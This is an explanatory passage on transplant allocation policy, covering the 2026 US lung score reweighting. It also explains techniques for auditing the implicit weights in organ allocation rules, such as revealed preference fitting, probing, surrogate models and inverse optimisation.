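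HRSA based its argument on the fact that an allocation score has no effect on an organ that staff place outside the list. Its representatives told the committee that about 15% of lungs had gone out of sequence in 2024, and that the practice had grown most where the 2023 policy had most increased travel and logistical difficulty. Changes had been large in the Northeast and Midwest and much smaller in the West. HRSA also said that skipping patients exposed the network to lawsuits, which diverted money from patient care.

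The committee's data gave some support to this account. The median number of transplant programmes among the first 25 places on a match run had risen from about 8 to 15 (OPTN, 2025, minutes of 30 October). Lungs were more likely to be allocated out of sequence when more programmes appeared near the top of the run. HRSA suggested that staff facing so many hospitals might be going straight to those most likely to accept.

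Committee members doubted that this was the main cause. Most skipping happened early in the match run, before staff had contacted many hospitals, and HRSA's representatives suggested that skipping had become a habit. One procurement organisation had placed only five lungs out of sequence that year. In four cases the donor's family or hospital had run out of time, and in the fifth a transplant team had pulled out late. A few organisations accounted for most cases nationally, which suggests that local practice matters a good deal.

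Members also explained why involving fewer hospitals might not save much time. The first candidate's team has an hour to reply, and staff then allow half an hour for each further candidate, even when several are at the same hospital, so reaching the twentieth candidate can take about 11 hours. Some members wanted staff to make offers in batches instead.

The skipping may itself have made access less equal. Type O patients received 87% of type O lungs placed in sequence, but only 78% of those placed out of sequence. HRSA and the patient groups could therefore both claim to be protecting patients from unfairness, but they disagreed about whether changing the weights would help.

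### The reweighting

Early simulations showed that giving efficiency more weight while keeping the existing distance scales would probably increase waiting-list deaths and widen the gap for type O patients. The committee opposed any change expected to increase deaths. It preferred to speed up improvements the board had already approved and to investigate the organisations that skipped patients most often.

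On 17 November, the committee considered three new combinations of distance scale and weight (OPTN, 2025). Twelve members voted to leave the score unchanged while they monitored the problem. The vice chair then asked which option they would choose if the board insisted on a change. Nine picked a weight of 15% with a steeper distance scale, and three abstained. In simulations, this option shortened the median journey by about 100 miles and cut the median number of programmes in the first 25 places from 16 to 14. Waiting-list deaths rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error.

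Three days later the board adopted the option as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2. The board's minutes (OPTN, 2025) record that out-of-sequence offers were already falling towards their level before the 2023 policy. Board members discussed whether the improvement would last once people were watched less closely. HRSA's representative had told the committee in October that the agency would not dictate the policy, but later minutes (OPTN, 2026) describe the change as a response to a HRSA directive.

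The new score took effect on 7 May 2026. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) confirms that efficiency now has a weight of 15%. To keep the total at 100%, the network multiplied every other weight by 85/90. The weight for each kind of survival fell from 25% to 23.61%, for biology from 15% to 14.17%, for being under 18 from 20% to 18.89%, and for having been a living donor from 5% to 4.72%.

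The exchange rates among these attributes have not changed. Under the 2023 score, being under 18 earned 20 points and each extra year of survival after transplant earned five, so being under 18 was worth about four extra years. It still is, at 18.89 points compared with 4.72 per year. But these attributes all count for less relative to distance than they did before. The weight on urgency, for example, has fallen from 2.5 times the weight on efficiency to about 1.6 times.

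Comparing only the weights makes the change look smaller than it is, because the board also replaced the distance scale. The points below come from putting the same distances into the old and new formulas.

| Distance from donor hospital (nautical miles) | Points in 2023 score (maximum 10) | Points in 2026 score (maximum 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15 |
| 100 | 8.84 | 13.20 |
| 400 | 8.43 | 12.75 |
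| 1,000 | 7.18 | 3.75 |

A patient 1,000 miles away used to score 1.25 points lower than an otherwise identical patient 400 miles away. The gap is now nine points, about seven times as large. If the board had kept the old scales and only raised the weight, the gap would have been about 1.9 points. Most of the increase at long range therefore comes from the new scale, although the resolution in the board's minutes mentions only the 15% weight.

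Suppose two patients differ only in urgency and distance from the donor. One is listed 400 miles away and is expected to live 100 days without a transplant. The other is listed 1,000 miles away. Under the 2023 score, the more distant patient came first if they were expected to live less than about 87 days. Under the new score, they come first only if they are expected to live less than about 28 days. The change is much smaller within 400 miles, because the new scale deducts only 2.25 points over that distance, compared with 1.57 before.

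### The objections and what followed

The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026) objects that the board acted before any public comment, overrode the committee, and chose to fix problems later instead of modelling them properly first. It also warns that more hard-to-match patients will die waiting.

The complaint about process is largely right. The public had two months to comment on the 2023 score before the board voted, but could comment on the new one only after it was in force. The board admitted in its minutes that the deadline limited the modelling. But the foundation's summary leaves out that the committee had chosen this version as its fallback. Some public commenters went too far in saying that the board had no data, since it had seen the simulations and HRSA's figures.

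The warning about deaths is plausible but unproven. The simulated increase was small and uncertain, and HRSA pointed out that a simulation may be a poor guide while many lungs are allocated out of sequence. But a registry representative told the committee that counting waiting-list deaths could miss some of the harm, because patients who wait longer may survive to transplant in much worse condition. The representative also worried about short patients, many of them women, who already had the lowest transplant rates. Short patients with type O blood face both disadvantages.

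Several commenters on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* cite a 2026 study by Valapour and colleagues in *CHEST*. It covered 3,917 adult candidates at 61 centres and found that fewer suitable donors were effectively available to patients in the West than in parts of the Midwest and South, even before the change. Modelling of the new weights also found that a stronger emphasis on distance moves hard-to-match patients, such as those with type O blood, further down the list. This supports the concern about access, though a lower rank in a model does not establish that more patients would die.

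Miller and Alcorn explain that federal regulation allows a patient's place of listing to count where this is needed for other aims, including efficient placement. One commenter misreads the regulation as forbidding geographical priorities altogether. The main question is how much place of listing needs to count to serve those other aims.

HRSA responded to the risk of harm by saying that the network could monitor the results and reverse the change. The monitoring plan calls for monthly figures on deaths, transplants and out-of-sequence offers, broken down by blood type, height, region and other traits. It treats August 2025 to May 2026 as a separate period because attention to the problem had increased before the score changed. An improvement that had already begun could otherwise be attributed to the new weights.

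Two months of data, which HRSA thought would be enough for a first look, will probably not reveal a change in deaths. The registry's representative warned that too few patients die on the waiting list for that, especially within small groups. Transplant rates and the urgency of patients at transplant should show harm sooner. In June, a board member asked for figures for each organ to be made public so that people could judge the lung change, and OPTN (2026) reports that HRSA was still building them.

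Public comment ran until 3 July 2026, according to HRSA's *May 2026 update* (2026). The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation joined the opposition, and the Lung Transplant Foundation counted nearly 350 comments sent through its website. In late November, HRSA's news included several recent board decisions, but none on the lung score. The emergency change expires in May 2027 unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it.

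### The kidney score

The network had begun to design a kidney score in much the same way, with a public priority exercise in 2022 followed by simulation and optimisation, but had paused the project by July 2025. In November, board members were still discussing what the trouble with lung allocation meant for restarting work on other organs, and HRSA's *August 2026 update* (2026) announces no restart. The network has therefore not yet used the 2022 priorities to allocate kidneys. If the work resumes, the designers could simulate how many hospitals procurement staff must contact, and ask those staff to try the ranked lists, before setting a weight for efficiency.

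## Recovering the weights implicit in a rule

The old American lung policy contained no weights. The 81% share for distance came from a score that analysts fitted to the policy's rankings. Their method, revealed preference analysis, works on any rule with recorded rankings.

### Fitting a score to match runs

Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, used the match runs for adult lung donors in 2018. There were 6,466 of them, with an average of 402 candidates each. The researchers fitted a rank-ordered logit model, which extends the logit model from two patients to a whole list. It treats the list as if someone had picked the first candidate from everyone, then the second from everyone left, and so on:

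Pr(observed order) = e^V₁ / (e^V₁ + e^V₂ + … + e^Vₙ) × e^V₂ / (e^V₂ + … + e^Vₙ) × …

V₁ is the value of the first-place candidate, V₂ that of the second-place candidate, and so on. In the invented survey, Q's value was 2.52 and P's was 2.16. S, who had waited as long as the scale allows, would have a value of 2.40. The chance of the order Q, S, P is 39% (Q first out of three) times 56% (S ahead of P), or 22%. If all orders were equally likely, it would be 17%. A computer searches for the coefficients that make the observed lists most probable.

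For adult donors, the result was

V = 0.040 × LAS − 0.007 × distance − 1.601 × child ± 1.008

LAS is the lung allocation score, the old measure of medical priority, which ran from 0 to 100. Distance is in nautical miles, and "child" is 1 for candidates under 12 and 0 for everyone else. The last term is added for candidates with the same blood type as the donor and subtracted for those whose type is only compatible.

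Stewart and colleagues apply the formula to two adults with the donor's blood type. Candidate A has an LAS of 50 and is 200 miles away, for a score of 2.000 − 1.400 + 1.008 = 1.608. Candidate B has an LAS of 90 and is 251 miles away, for a score of 2.851. The fitted score ranks B first, but the old policy ranked A first because B was just outside the 250-mile boundary.

As in a conjoint survey, dividing one coefficient by another gives an exchange rate. An extra 25 points of LAS add 1 to a candidate's value, and so does being 143 miles closer. Having the donor's blood type instead of a different but compatible one is worth 288 miles. These figures are approximate because the researchers calculated them from coefficients rounded to three decimal places. The distance coefficient could be between 0.0065 and 0.0075, so 25 points of LAS could be worth between about 133 and 154 miles.

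The researchers fitted a separate model to 534 match runs for donors under 18. Being under 12 added 1.946 to a candidate's value in this model but subtracted 1.601 in the model for adult donors. The policy put young children behind older candidates for adult lungs but gave them priority for most children's lungs. A single model for all donors would have blended these two opposite rules, so an auditor should find out how many rules a system contains before fitting a model.

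In a survey, the noise in a logit model includes people's inconsistency. The lung policy was a computer program that always ranked the same candidates the same way, so here the noise represents the mismatch between the policy and a weighted sum. If a weighted sum had reproduced every list perfectly, multiplying all its coefficients by ever larger numbers would have kept making the lists more probable under the model. The size of a single coefficient therefore means little, and only the ratios between coefficients can be interpreted. The standard errors are very small (less than 0.001 for distance) because the data contain 2.6 million ranked candidates, and they are not evidence that a weighted sum is the right description of the policy.

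### Checking the fit

Stewart and colleagues then used the fitted score to rank the candidates in 2,359 of the match runs and compared the result with the policy's order. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of candidate pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.80, so the two rankings agreed on about 90% of pairs. At that rate, they would disagree on about 8,000 pairs in a list of 402 candidates. On the worst list, tau was 0.27, so they agreed on only 64% of pairs.

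Tau counts every pair equally, but most candidates on a long list never receive an offer. According to Alcorn, transplant teams usually accept lungs within the first few offers. An auditor should therefore also check how often the two rankings put the same candidate first and how many of the top ten they share. The disagreements also follow a pattern, and many involve very sick patients just outside a boundary, like candidate B, for whom the difference between the policy and the fitted score matters most.

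### What the distance coefficient hides

The old policy divided candidates into zones that ended 250, 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,500 miles from the donor hospital. Distance made no difference within a zone, but nothing could make up for being in a farther zone. The coefficient of −0.007 blends these two effects.

Suppose two adults with the same blood type are 10 and 240 miles from the donor. Under the fitted score, the more distant one needs an LAS about 40 points higher to tie, whereas one extra point was enough to rank first under the policy. If the two are instead 249 and 251 miles away, the more distant one needs only a third of a point more to tie under the fitted score, but no LAS was high enough to put that candidate first under the policy.

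The blend also depends on where the candidates are. If everyone on the lists had been within 250 miles, the same policy would have produced a distance coefficient of about zero. Two auditors could therefore study an unchanged rule in different years and find different weights.

To detect this, the auditor can add a separate term for each zone to the model. The fitted gaps between zones would become extremely large, a sign of absolute priority, and distance within a zone would have almost no effect.

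Stewart and colleagues chose a straight line because they wanted a workable score without hard boundaries. UNOS, the organisation that ran the network at the time, called the model "an approximation of the system". It was good enough for the lung committee to use as a baseline for its new score and as a possible fallback if the community could not agree on one. But the model is a poor description of how the old policy treated any particular pair of patients.

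### Why the share for distance can be 81% or 48%

To compare attributes, Stewart and colleagues multiplied each attribute's coefficient by its range in the data. The farthest candidate was 4,415 miles from the donor, so distance could change a candidate's value by up to 30.907. Dividing 30.907 by the total for all four attributes gives distance's share. The right-hand columns show the same calculation with distances capped at 1,000 miles.

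| Attribute | Largest effect, all distances | Share | Largest effect, up to 1,000 miles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 30.907 | 81% | 7.000 | 48% |
| LAS | 3.849 | 10% | 3.849 | 27% |
| Blood type | 2.016 | 5% | 2.016 | 14% |
| Being under 12 | 1.601 | 4% | 1.601 | 11% |
| Total | 38.373 | 100% | 14.466 | 100% |

The coefficients and exchange rates are the same in both versions. Distance's share falls by two-fifths only because the second version leaves out candidates more than 1,000 miles away, who rarely had a realistic chance of getting the organ under the old policy. With a cap of 250 miles, distance's share would be 19%, although the policy ignored distance within that radius.

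An auditor who reports a share should state the range used to calculate it, and preferably use the range among candidates who receive offers. Exchange rates are safer to compare because they don't depend on the most distant candidate in the data.

### Choosing a technique

Revealed preference analysis needs only past rankings, but it assumes that the rule is close to a weighted sum. Other techniques suit other situations.

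| Situation | Technique | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has past rankings from a rule close to a weighted sum | Revealed preference analysis | Average weights and exchange rates |
| The auditor can run the rule on made-up patients | Controlled probing | The effect of each trait, including sudden jumps |
| The rule is too complex to read, but the auditor has many of its outputs | Surrogate model | A simpler approximation of the rule |
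| Someone made the decisions to serve a goal over time | Inverse optimisation | Goals that would make the decisions the best ones |
| One consideration seems to come before all others | Model of strict priority | The order of considerations and the gaps that count |

### Controlled probing

In controlled probing, an auditor gives the rule two cases that differ in a single trait and compares the results. The auditor doesn't need to know how the rule works inside. Narayanan and colleagues describe Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old British liver patient. The health service repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand the scoring algorithm, but she found a web app that calculated the score and used it to discover the algorithm's bias against younger patients.

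Probing the British score also exposes an error that Attia, Rowe and colleagues reported in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023). Changing a patient's record from "no cancer" to "cancer", with everything else the same, raises the predicted survival without a transplant.

A probe shows what a rule does but not why. Narayanan and colleagues describe a model that predicted a lower risk of complications for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, but it arose because hospitals sent patients with asthma to intensive care, where they got better treatment. Using the model to decide who needed intensive care would have endangered those patients.

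An auditor who can see only rankings can still measure the exchange rate between two criteria by varying the inputs. In the invented score, the auditor enters two copies of P and lowers one copy's expected benefit from 0.4 to 0.3, which puts it second. The auditor then raises that copy's urgency from 0.8 in small steps, and it moves into first place just above 0.875. A rise of 0.075 in urgency therefore makes up for a fall of 0.1 in expected benefit, so urgency has about 1.33 times the weight of expected benefit. This matches the true weights of 40 and 30.

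The auditor should repeat this from several starting points. If the exchange rate is always the same, the rule is probably a weighted sum with linear rating scales. If it changes with the level of urgency or benefit, one of the scales is curved or has a threshold. If it changes when both copies get a longer waiting time, the traits interact. If even the highest urgency can't make up for a tiny loss on another trait, that trait probably has absolute priority. Testing the old lung policy at 249 and 251 miles would have shown this immediately.

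The made-up patients have to be realistic. A complex model may behave erratically on combinations that never occur, such as a very low LAS in a patient who needs a ventilator, and the auditor could mistake this for a value judgement. The technique also works on language models, though their answers may vary from one run to the next.

### Surrogate models

A surrogate is a simple model fitted to the outputs of a complex one. The auditor can fit one surrogate to the whole rule, as in the lung study, or a different one around each patient. LIME, a popular method of the second kind, makes many slight changes to a patient's traits, records how the complex model's output changes, and fits a small weighted sum to the results.

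These local explanations can be badly wrong. Qin, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Closing the loop in medical decision support by understanding clinical decision-making*, trained a neural network to predict which liver offers American doctors would accept, and used LIME to explain it. They then changed one trait at a time across 200 offers and checked whether the prediction moved in the direction the explanation implied. It did only 46.8% of the time, no better than chance. The same test is worth running before relying on a surrogate.

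Qin and colleagues propose iTransplant, a model with the weights built in. A neural network computes a set of weights from each patient's traits. The model multiplies these weights by features of the offer, such as the donor's age and location, and a logit formula turns the total into a probability of acceptance. In the same test, its weights gave the right direction 85% of the time. The errors probably come from changes to the patient's own traits, because these also change the weights.

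Building the weights into the model barely reduced its accuracy. If we pick one accepted and one declined offer at random, iTransplant gives the accepted one a higher chance of acceptance about 90% of the time, the same as the unrestricted network. Logistic regression, which uses one set of weights for every patient, does so 79% of the time. This suggests that doctors weigh the same donor traits differently for different patients. For example, livers from elsewhere in the region were more acceptable in a group where 62% of patients had liver cancer and a low MELD score. Such patients can tolerate a liver that has spent longer in transit.

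The study also compared two hospitals by fitting a model to each. Their average predicted chances of acceptance differed by only half a percentage point, but the predictions for individual patients differed by 11 points on average. An audit that compared only the hospitals' averages would have missed these differences. For one very sick 38-year-old who was offered a liver from a 53-year-old donor, one hospital's model predicted a 72% chance of acceptance and the other's predicted 21%.

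The weights are harder to interpret as values. iTransplant assumes that doctors judge each offer by its immediate benefit, but a doctor may turn down a good organ because a better one is likely to come. In *Spotlight*, Waldinger describes research on American kidney offers, which patients mostly refuse. Their priority rises as they wait, which gives them a strong incentive to wait for a better kidney. If the same thing happens with livers, iTransplant will treat some refusals as a dislike of the donor's traits when the patient was only waiting for a better liver.

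### Inverse optimisation

Inverse optimisation starts from a decision and looks for goals that would make that decision the best one. It can take account of waiting for a better moment, which iTransplant leaves out.

Erkin, Bailey and colleagues (2010), in *Eliciting Patients' Revealed Preferences*, used it to study patients who have a willing living liver donor and so can choose when to have the transplant. Their model describes how a patient's MELD score is likely to change over time. At each point, the patient can have the transplant or wait. They first counted every day of life equally, then adjusted the values of the days until the patient's actual choice became the best one.

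In one example of the method, a patient had the transplant earlier than would have maximised life expectancy. The model lowered the value of life before the transplant and left the value of life after it unchanged.

Suppose a patient would live 14.5 years after a transplant today. If the patient waits a year, they will live that year with the disease and then 14 years after the transplant, for a total of 15. Someone who cares only about length of life should wait. If the patient chooses the transplant today, we can infer only that a year with the disease is worth between 0 and 0.5 healthy years to them.

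The patient may also value that year fully but want to stop worrying about when to have the operation. Erkin and colleagues accept that their results could reflect either poor quality of life before the transplant or a wish to get the decision over with. Poor quality of life might justify extra priority under an allocation rule, but a wish to settle the matter probably wouldn't.

Batun, Schaefer and Roberts (2010), in *Optimal Liver Acceptance Policies for Risk-Sensitive Patients*, tested whether attitudes to risk could explain when patients had their transplants. Of 468 patients who received livers from living donors, 61 had the transplant at the time that maximised their life expectancy. Dislike of risk could explain the timing for another 157. In the model, only a liking for risk could explain the timing for the other 250.

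It seems unlikely that more than half of these patients wanted to risk their lives. Batun and colleagues conclude that attitudes to risk can't fully explain the timing. It may also have depended on, for example, when the donor could take time off work. Inverse optimisation can usually find some goal that fits a decision, so an implausible goal suggests that the model has left something out.

*Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) explains that a range of goals usually fits a single best decision, and that seeing the same decision again doesn't narrow the range. To narrow it, the auditor needs decisions made in different circumstances. The paper's method therefore reports the whole range instead of a single answer.

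### Models of strict priority

Some rules rank patients by one criterion and use the next only when patients are nearly tied. This is called a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words similarly, by the first letter and then the second. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, built a model that learns such an order from past choices, along with how big a difference has to be before it counts.

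They applied it to American liver transplants, using 2.45 million comparisons between the patient who received a liver and others on the waiting list. The model could use only two traits: need, based on how soon the patient would die without a transplant, and benefit, the number of days the transplant would add to the patient's life.

The researchers first fitted a weighted sum, with coefficients of 0.0137 for need and 0.0086 for benefit. In this model, each day of difference in need offsets about 1.6 days of difference in benefit, however large the difference in need is. In the strict-priority model, by contrast, need came first, and benefit mattered mainly when patients differed in need by less than about 64 days. Differences in benefit of less than about 34 days mostly didn't count.

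Hüyük and colleagues say that once the difference in need exceeds 65 days, the needier patient is guaranteed to get the liver. But their formula gives only probabilities, so it doesn't support a guarantee. If one patient is needier by 65 days but the other would benefit far more, the needier patient comes first only about half the time. The difference has to reach roughly 275 days before that chance rises to 95%.

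The results also mix the network's priorities with those of doctors. The network offered livers in order of MELD, which measures need, and doctors then turned some down to wait for a better match. The records of who received each liver reflect both steps, so an auditor who wants to know only what the allocation rule does should use match runs instead.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to tell a strict order from a weighted sum. In a simulated cancer treatment task where the true rule was a strict order, the strict-priority model predicted 92.4% of choices and a single weighted sum predicted 89.1%. An auditor can better distinguish them by looking at cases where the two models disagree, such as when one patient is moderately needier but the other would benefit enormously more. If the rule nearly always chooses the needier patient, however much more the other would benefit, a weighted sum is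 the wrong description of it.

### What rankings can't reveal

Very different weights can produce the same ranking. Suppose a match run ranks four patients from the earlier examples in the order V, Q, S, P. The headings give the weights for urgency, expected benefit, waiting time and being hard to match.

| Patient | Ratings | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 45, 45, 10, 0 | 60, 0, 15, 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
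| V | 0.7, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 | 64 | 68 | 62 |
| Q | 0.5, 0.9, 0.3, 1 | 63 | 66 | 59.5 |
| S | 0.7, 0.4, 1, 0 | 60 | 59.5 | 57 |
| P | 0.8, 0.4, 0.5, 0 | 54 | 59 | 55.5 |

All three sets of weights reproduce the ranking exactly, although one gives hard-to-match patients no priority and another ignores expected benefit. To measure this uncertainty, the auditor can compute the lowest and highest value of each weight that still reproduces the ranking. Here, the weight for being hard to match can be anything from 0 to about 29. The auditor should then look for new pairs of patients that would narrow the range. For instance, if the rule ranks a hard-to-match patient above an otherwise identical one, the weight can't be zero.

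Correlated traits cause a similar problem. Suppose every patient in the records had the same rating for waiting time as for urgency. Weights of 40 for urgency and 20 for waiting time would give the same scores as 60 and 0, or 0 and 60. An analyst could learn from the records only that the two weights add up to 60.

Real traits are seldom perfectly correlated, but some nearly are. iTransplant includes both MELD and MELD-Na, a version of the same score that accounts for sodium in the blood, so how it divides weight between them probably means little. Such a division is suspect if the weights change a lot when the auditor fits the model to a different half of the records, yet the model fits equally well. If the auditor can run the rule, testing it on made-up patients with high urgency and a short wait will separate the effects of urgency and waiting time. Otherwise, it is better to report one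 combined weight.

Proxies can hide the effect of a trait that the rule doesn't use directly. For example, a rule that ranks people with hepatitis C lower may disadvantage an ethnic group in which the infection is more common. A probe that changes only the ethnic group on a patient's record would miss this, because the patient's rank would stay the same. The auditor also has to compare how real patients in each group rank, then check whether the gap shrinks among patients with the same hepatitis C status.

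Conversely, if the auditor's records leave out hepatitis C, the fitted model may give weight to ethnic group even though the rule never uses it. Probing would correct this error, because changing only the ethnic group would leave the ranking unchanged.

A recorded trait can also be a proxy for an unrecorded one. Alcorn describes an analysis that found that survival after a lung transplant was related to how long the lungs had been without a blood supply, but not to how far they had travelled. If travel had caused the difference, survival should also have varied with distance. The lung committee concluded that the longer times reflected sicker patients and more complicated operations. Checking a second measure that should show the same effect is a good way to avoid mistaking a proxy for a cause.

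Traits missing from the records are the hardest to recover. Alcorn notes that some doctors consider clinical information that hospitals don't report to the network in a usable form. The auditor can look for patients who match on every recorded trait but were treated differently. If a fixed computer program ranks such patients in a consistent order, it must be using something else. For example, Stewart and colleagues left waiting time out of their model, but the old policy used it to break ties. An auditor who didn't know this could have discovered it by noticing that the candidate who had waited longer always ranked above otherwise identical candidates.

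When doctors make the decisions, they may treat matching patients differently only because they are inconsistent. If the differences follow a pattern, such as one hospital repeatedly refusing livers that another accepts for similar patients, the auditor can ask the doctors what they were considering.

Before using one of these techniques on a real rule, the auditor should test it on a made-up rule with known weights. For example, they can rank the patients in the real records using weights of 40, 30, 20 and 10, then see whether the technique recovers those numbers from the rankings. If the weight of 10 for being hard to match comes back as 2 or 25, the technique can't measure that weight reliably from those records, and the auditor needs more varied patients or direct access to the rule.

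## Testing whether a rule matches what stakeholders endorsed

Once an auditor knows a rule's implicit weights, they can compare them with the weights stakeholders endorsed. The two sets will almost never be identical, so someone has to decide how large a difference matters. The audit also has to examine the rule's results, because even a rule with exactly the endorsed weights can produce results stakeholders would reject.

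### Fixing the standard and the tolerance

The auditor first writes down the endorsed standard: the weights, the rating scales, any minimum requirements or tie-breakers, and who accepted them. The tolerance is how far a rule may depart from this standard and still pass.

Setting the tolerance is a value judgement. With a tolerance of five points, a patient with a four-point lead can lose the organ without anyone calling it a fault. Stakeholders should therefore help set the tolerance before anyone sees the results, because afterwards it is easy to find one that lets the rule pass.

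Suppose stakeholders have endorsed the invented score, with 40 points for urgency, 30 for expected benefit, 20 for waiting time and 10 for being hard to match. They have also agreed on three limits:

- Each of the rule's exchange rates must be between 0.8 and 1.25 times the endorsed one.
- When the endorsed score puts one patient at least five points ahead of another, the rule may reverse their order in no more than 2% of cases.
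- No group's chance of a transplant may fall more than 5% below what it would be under the endorsed score.

### Comparing exchange rates

A hospital wants to use a rule that a computer learned from past decisions. The rule adds 2.0 for the highest urgency, 0.15 for each year of life gained, 0.08 for each year of waiting and 0.2 for being hard to match. The auditor first has to convert these numbers to the rating scales that stakeholders endorsed. Those scales run to twenty years for expected benefit and ten years for waiting time, so the coefficients become 2.0, 3.0, 0.8 and 0.2. Dividing each by their total, 6.0, gives weights of about 33, 50, 13 and 3 percent.

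Using the wrong scale can reverse the finding. If the auditor assumed that the scale for expected benefit ended at five years, the coefficient for expected benefit would be 0.75 and the weights would be about 53, 20, 21 and 5. The rule would seem to favour urgency even more than stakeholders wanted, when it actually favours expected benefit.

| Exchange rate | Endorsed | Learned | Learned ÷ endorsed |
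|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in urgency that offsets a loss of two years of benefit | 0.075 | 0.15 | 2.0 |
| Years of benefit that one year of waiting offsets | 1.33 | 0.53 | 0.4 |
| Years of benefit that being hard to match offsets | 6.7 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

All three exchange rates are outside the limits. In the last, being hard to match is worth only a fifth as many years of life as stakeholders agreed. The weights alone make this difference look minor, because 3 points is only seven fewer than 10.

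These figures are estimates, because the endorsed weights may come from a sample of respondents and the learned weights from a sample of match runs. To measure the uncertainty, the auditor can use a bootstrap. The auditor randomly draws a new sample from the original respondents, with repeats allowed, and fits the endorsed weights again, then does the same with the match runs and the learned rule and recalculates the ratios in the last column. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a range for each ratio. Resampling should keep each person's answers together and each match run's rankings together, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other, as do the rankings within one list.

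If a panel voted on the exact weights, the endorsed weights were not fitted to data, so they cannot be resampled. The uncertainty is whether another panel would have chosen different weights, and the only way to find out is to convene one.

A rule passes only if the whole range for each ratio is within the limits. Suppose the range for the first ratio is 1.5 to 2.7. All of it is above the upper limit of 1.25, so the rule fails. If the range for the last ratio is 0.05 to 0.9, only part of it is within the limits, so the result is inconclusive and the auditor needs more data. Many audits would wrongly pass a rule with an inconclusive result because they found "no significant difference".

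### Comparing rankings

The learned rule and the endorsed score both rank Q above P (the learned rule by 69 points to 53), so testing this pair would not reveal the problem. The auditor needs pairs whose order depends on the exchange rates in dispute. For example, patient W needs a transplant very urgently but would gain little from it, while patient X's need is less urgent but X would gain much more. The endorsed score puts W first by 55 to 48, and the learned rule puts X first by about 59 to 52.

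The table adds W and X to four patients from the earlier examples. The ratings are for urgency, expected benefit, waiting time and being hard to match.

| Patient | Ratings | Endorsed score | Endorsed rank | Learned score | Learned rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.7, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 | 64 | 1 | 66.7 | 2 |
| Q | 0.5, 0.9, 0.3, 1 | 63 | 2 | 69.0 | 1 |
| S | 0.7, 0.4, 1, 0 | 60 | 3 | 56.7 | 4 |
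| W | 0.9, 0.3, 0.5, 0 | 55 | 4 | 51.7 | 6 |
| P | 0.8, 0.4, 0.5, 0 | 54 | 5 | 53.3 | 5 |
| X | 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0 | 48 | 6 | 58.7 | 3 |

Six patients make 15 pairs, and the learned rule reverses five of them. That gives a Kendall's tau of 0.33, compared with 0.80 for a rule that reverses one pair in ten.

The five reversals vary in seriousness. In two of them, between V and Q and between W and P, the endorsed scores differ by only one point. In the other three, X overtakes patients whose endorsed scores are 6, 7 and 12 points higher. Endorsed scores differ by at least five points in 11 pairs, and the learned rule reverses three of these (27%), far above the 2% limit. But the small reversal between V and Q also matters here, because it changes who gets the organ.

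A learned rule can have a high tau and still seriously harm a small group. Suppose a list has 100 patients, five of whom are hard to match. The learned rule moves these five from the top of the endorsed ranking to the bottom and keeps everyone else in the same order. This reverses 475 of the 4,950 pairs, so tau is 0.81, slightly higher than the average for the score that Stewart and colleagues fitted to the old lung policy.

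The auditor can catch this by checking only pairs with one patient from the group and one from outside it. In this example, the rule reverses every such pair to the disadvantage of the hard-to-match patient. Averaging over match runs can hide the same problem. If tau is 1 on ninety lists and 0.5 on ten, the average is 0.95, but the ten bad lists may all be from donors who suited one group.

For some rules, the auditor also has to vary the donor. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that a patient's score under the British liver scheme differs for each liver because it also depends on the donor. Testing the patients against one typical donor could miss a reversal that occurs only with older or smaller livers.

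### Why matching weights can give different results

To compare results, the auditor simulates both rules with the same donors and patients, then records transplants, deaths and waiting times for each group. The results depend on the weights, but also on the predictions behind the ratings, who is on the list and how hospitals respond to offers.

The Transplant Benefit Score, the British liver scheme's measure of five-year survival gain, shows how much the predictions matter. It gives equal weight to a day of survival with a transplant and a day without one, as the scheme's stated aim of gaining life-years requires, so an auditor who checked only the weights would find nothing wrong.

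PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) quotes a 2024 modelling study that tested the score on patients from the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh. The study calculated scores for 1,808 people whose liver disease was severe enough for the waiting list. The figures below are medians, so the differences between the survival times don't exactly match the scores.

| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
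|---|---|---|
| Disease severity on UKELD, a British formula based on blood tests | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant, in days | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant, in days | 263 | 861 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

The two groups were equally ill by this measure, but the older patients' median score was nearly twice as high. The older patients were predicted to live 26 days longer than the younger ones if both groups received a transplant, but 598 days less if neither did. About 96% of the older group's advantage therefore came from predicted survival without a transplant. American and continental European formulas for disease severity did not favour older patients in the same comparison.

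The five-year cap explains why the "with a transplant" half hardly differs between the groups. Under a cap of h years, a patient's counted gain is

gain = min(years with a transplant, h) − min(years without a transplant, h)

Suppose a younger patient would live 40 years with a transplant and six without, and an older patient would live 12 years with it and one without.

| Cap | Younger patient's gain | Older patient's gain |
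|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 − 5 = 0 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| 10 years | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| 20 years | 20 − 6 = 14 | 12 − 1 = 11 |
| None | 40 − 6 = 34 | 12 − 1 = 11 |

A five-year cap gives the younger patient no credit for a transplant that would add 34 years of life. Even with a ten-year cap, the older patient ranks higher; the order changes only when the cap is longer than 17 years. A modest extension might therefore change little for some patients, and a long one would rely on predictions supported by much less evidence.

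According to the modelling study, biases in the waiting-list data could also have made the predictions inaccurate. For example, if doctors used to give transplants quickly to the sickest young patients, the records would contain few young people who died while waiting, and a model fitted to those records would overestimate how long young patients can survive without a transplant. Extending the cap would not correct a bias in the "without a transplant" half of the score, so an auditor should check each half against what happened to patients of different ages.

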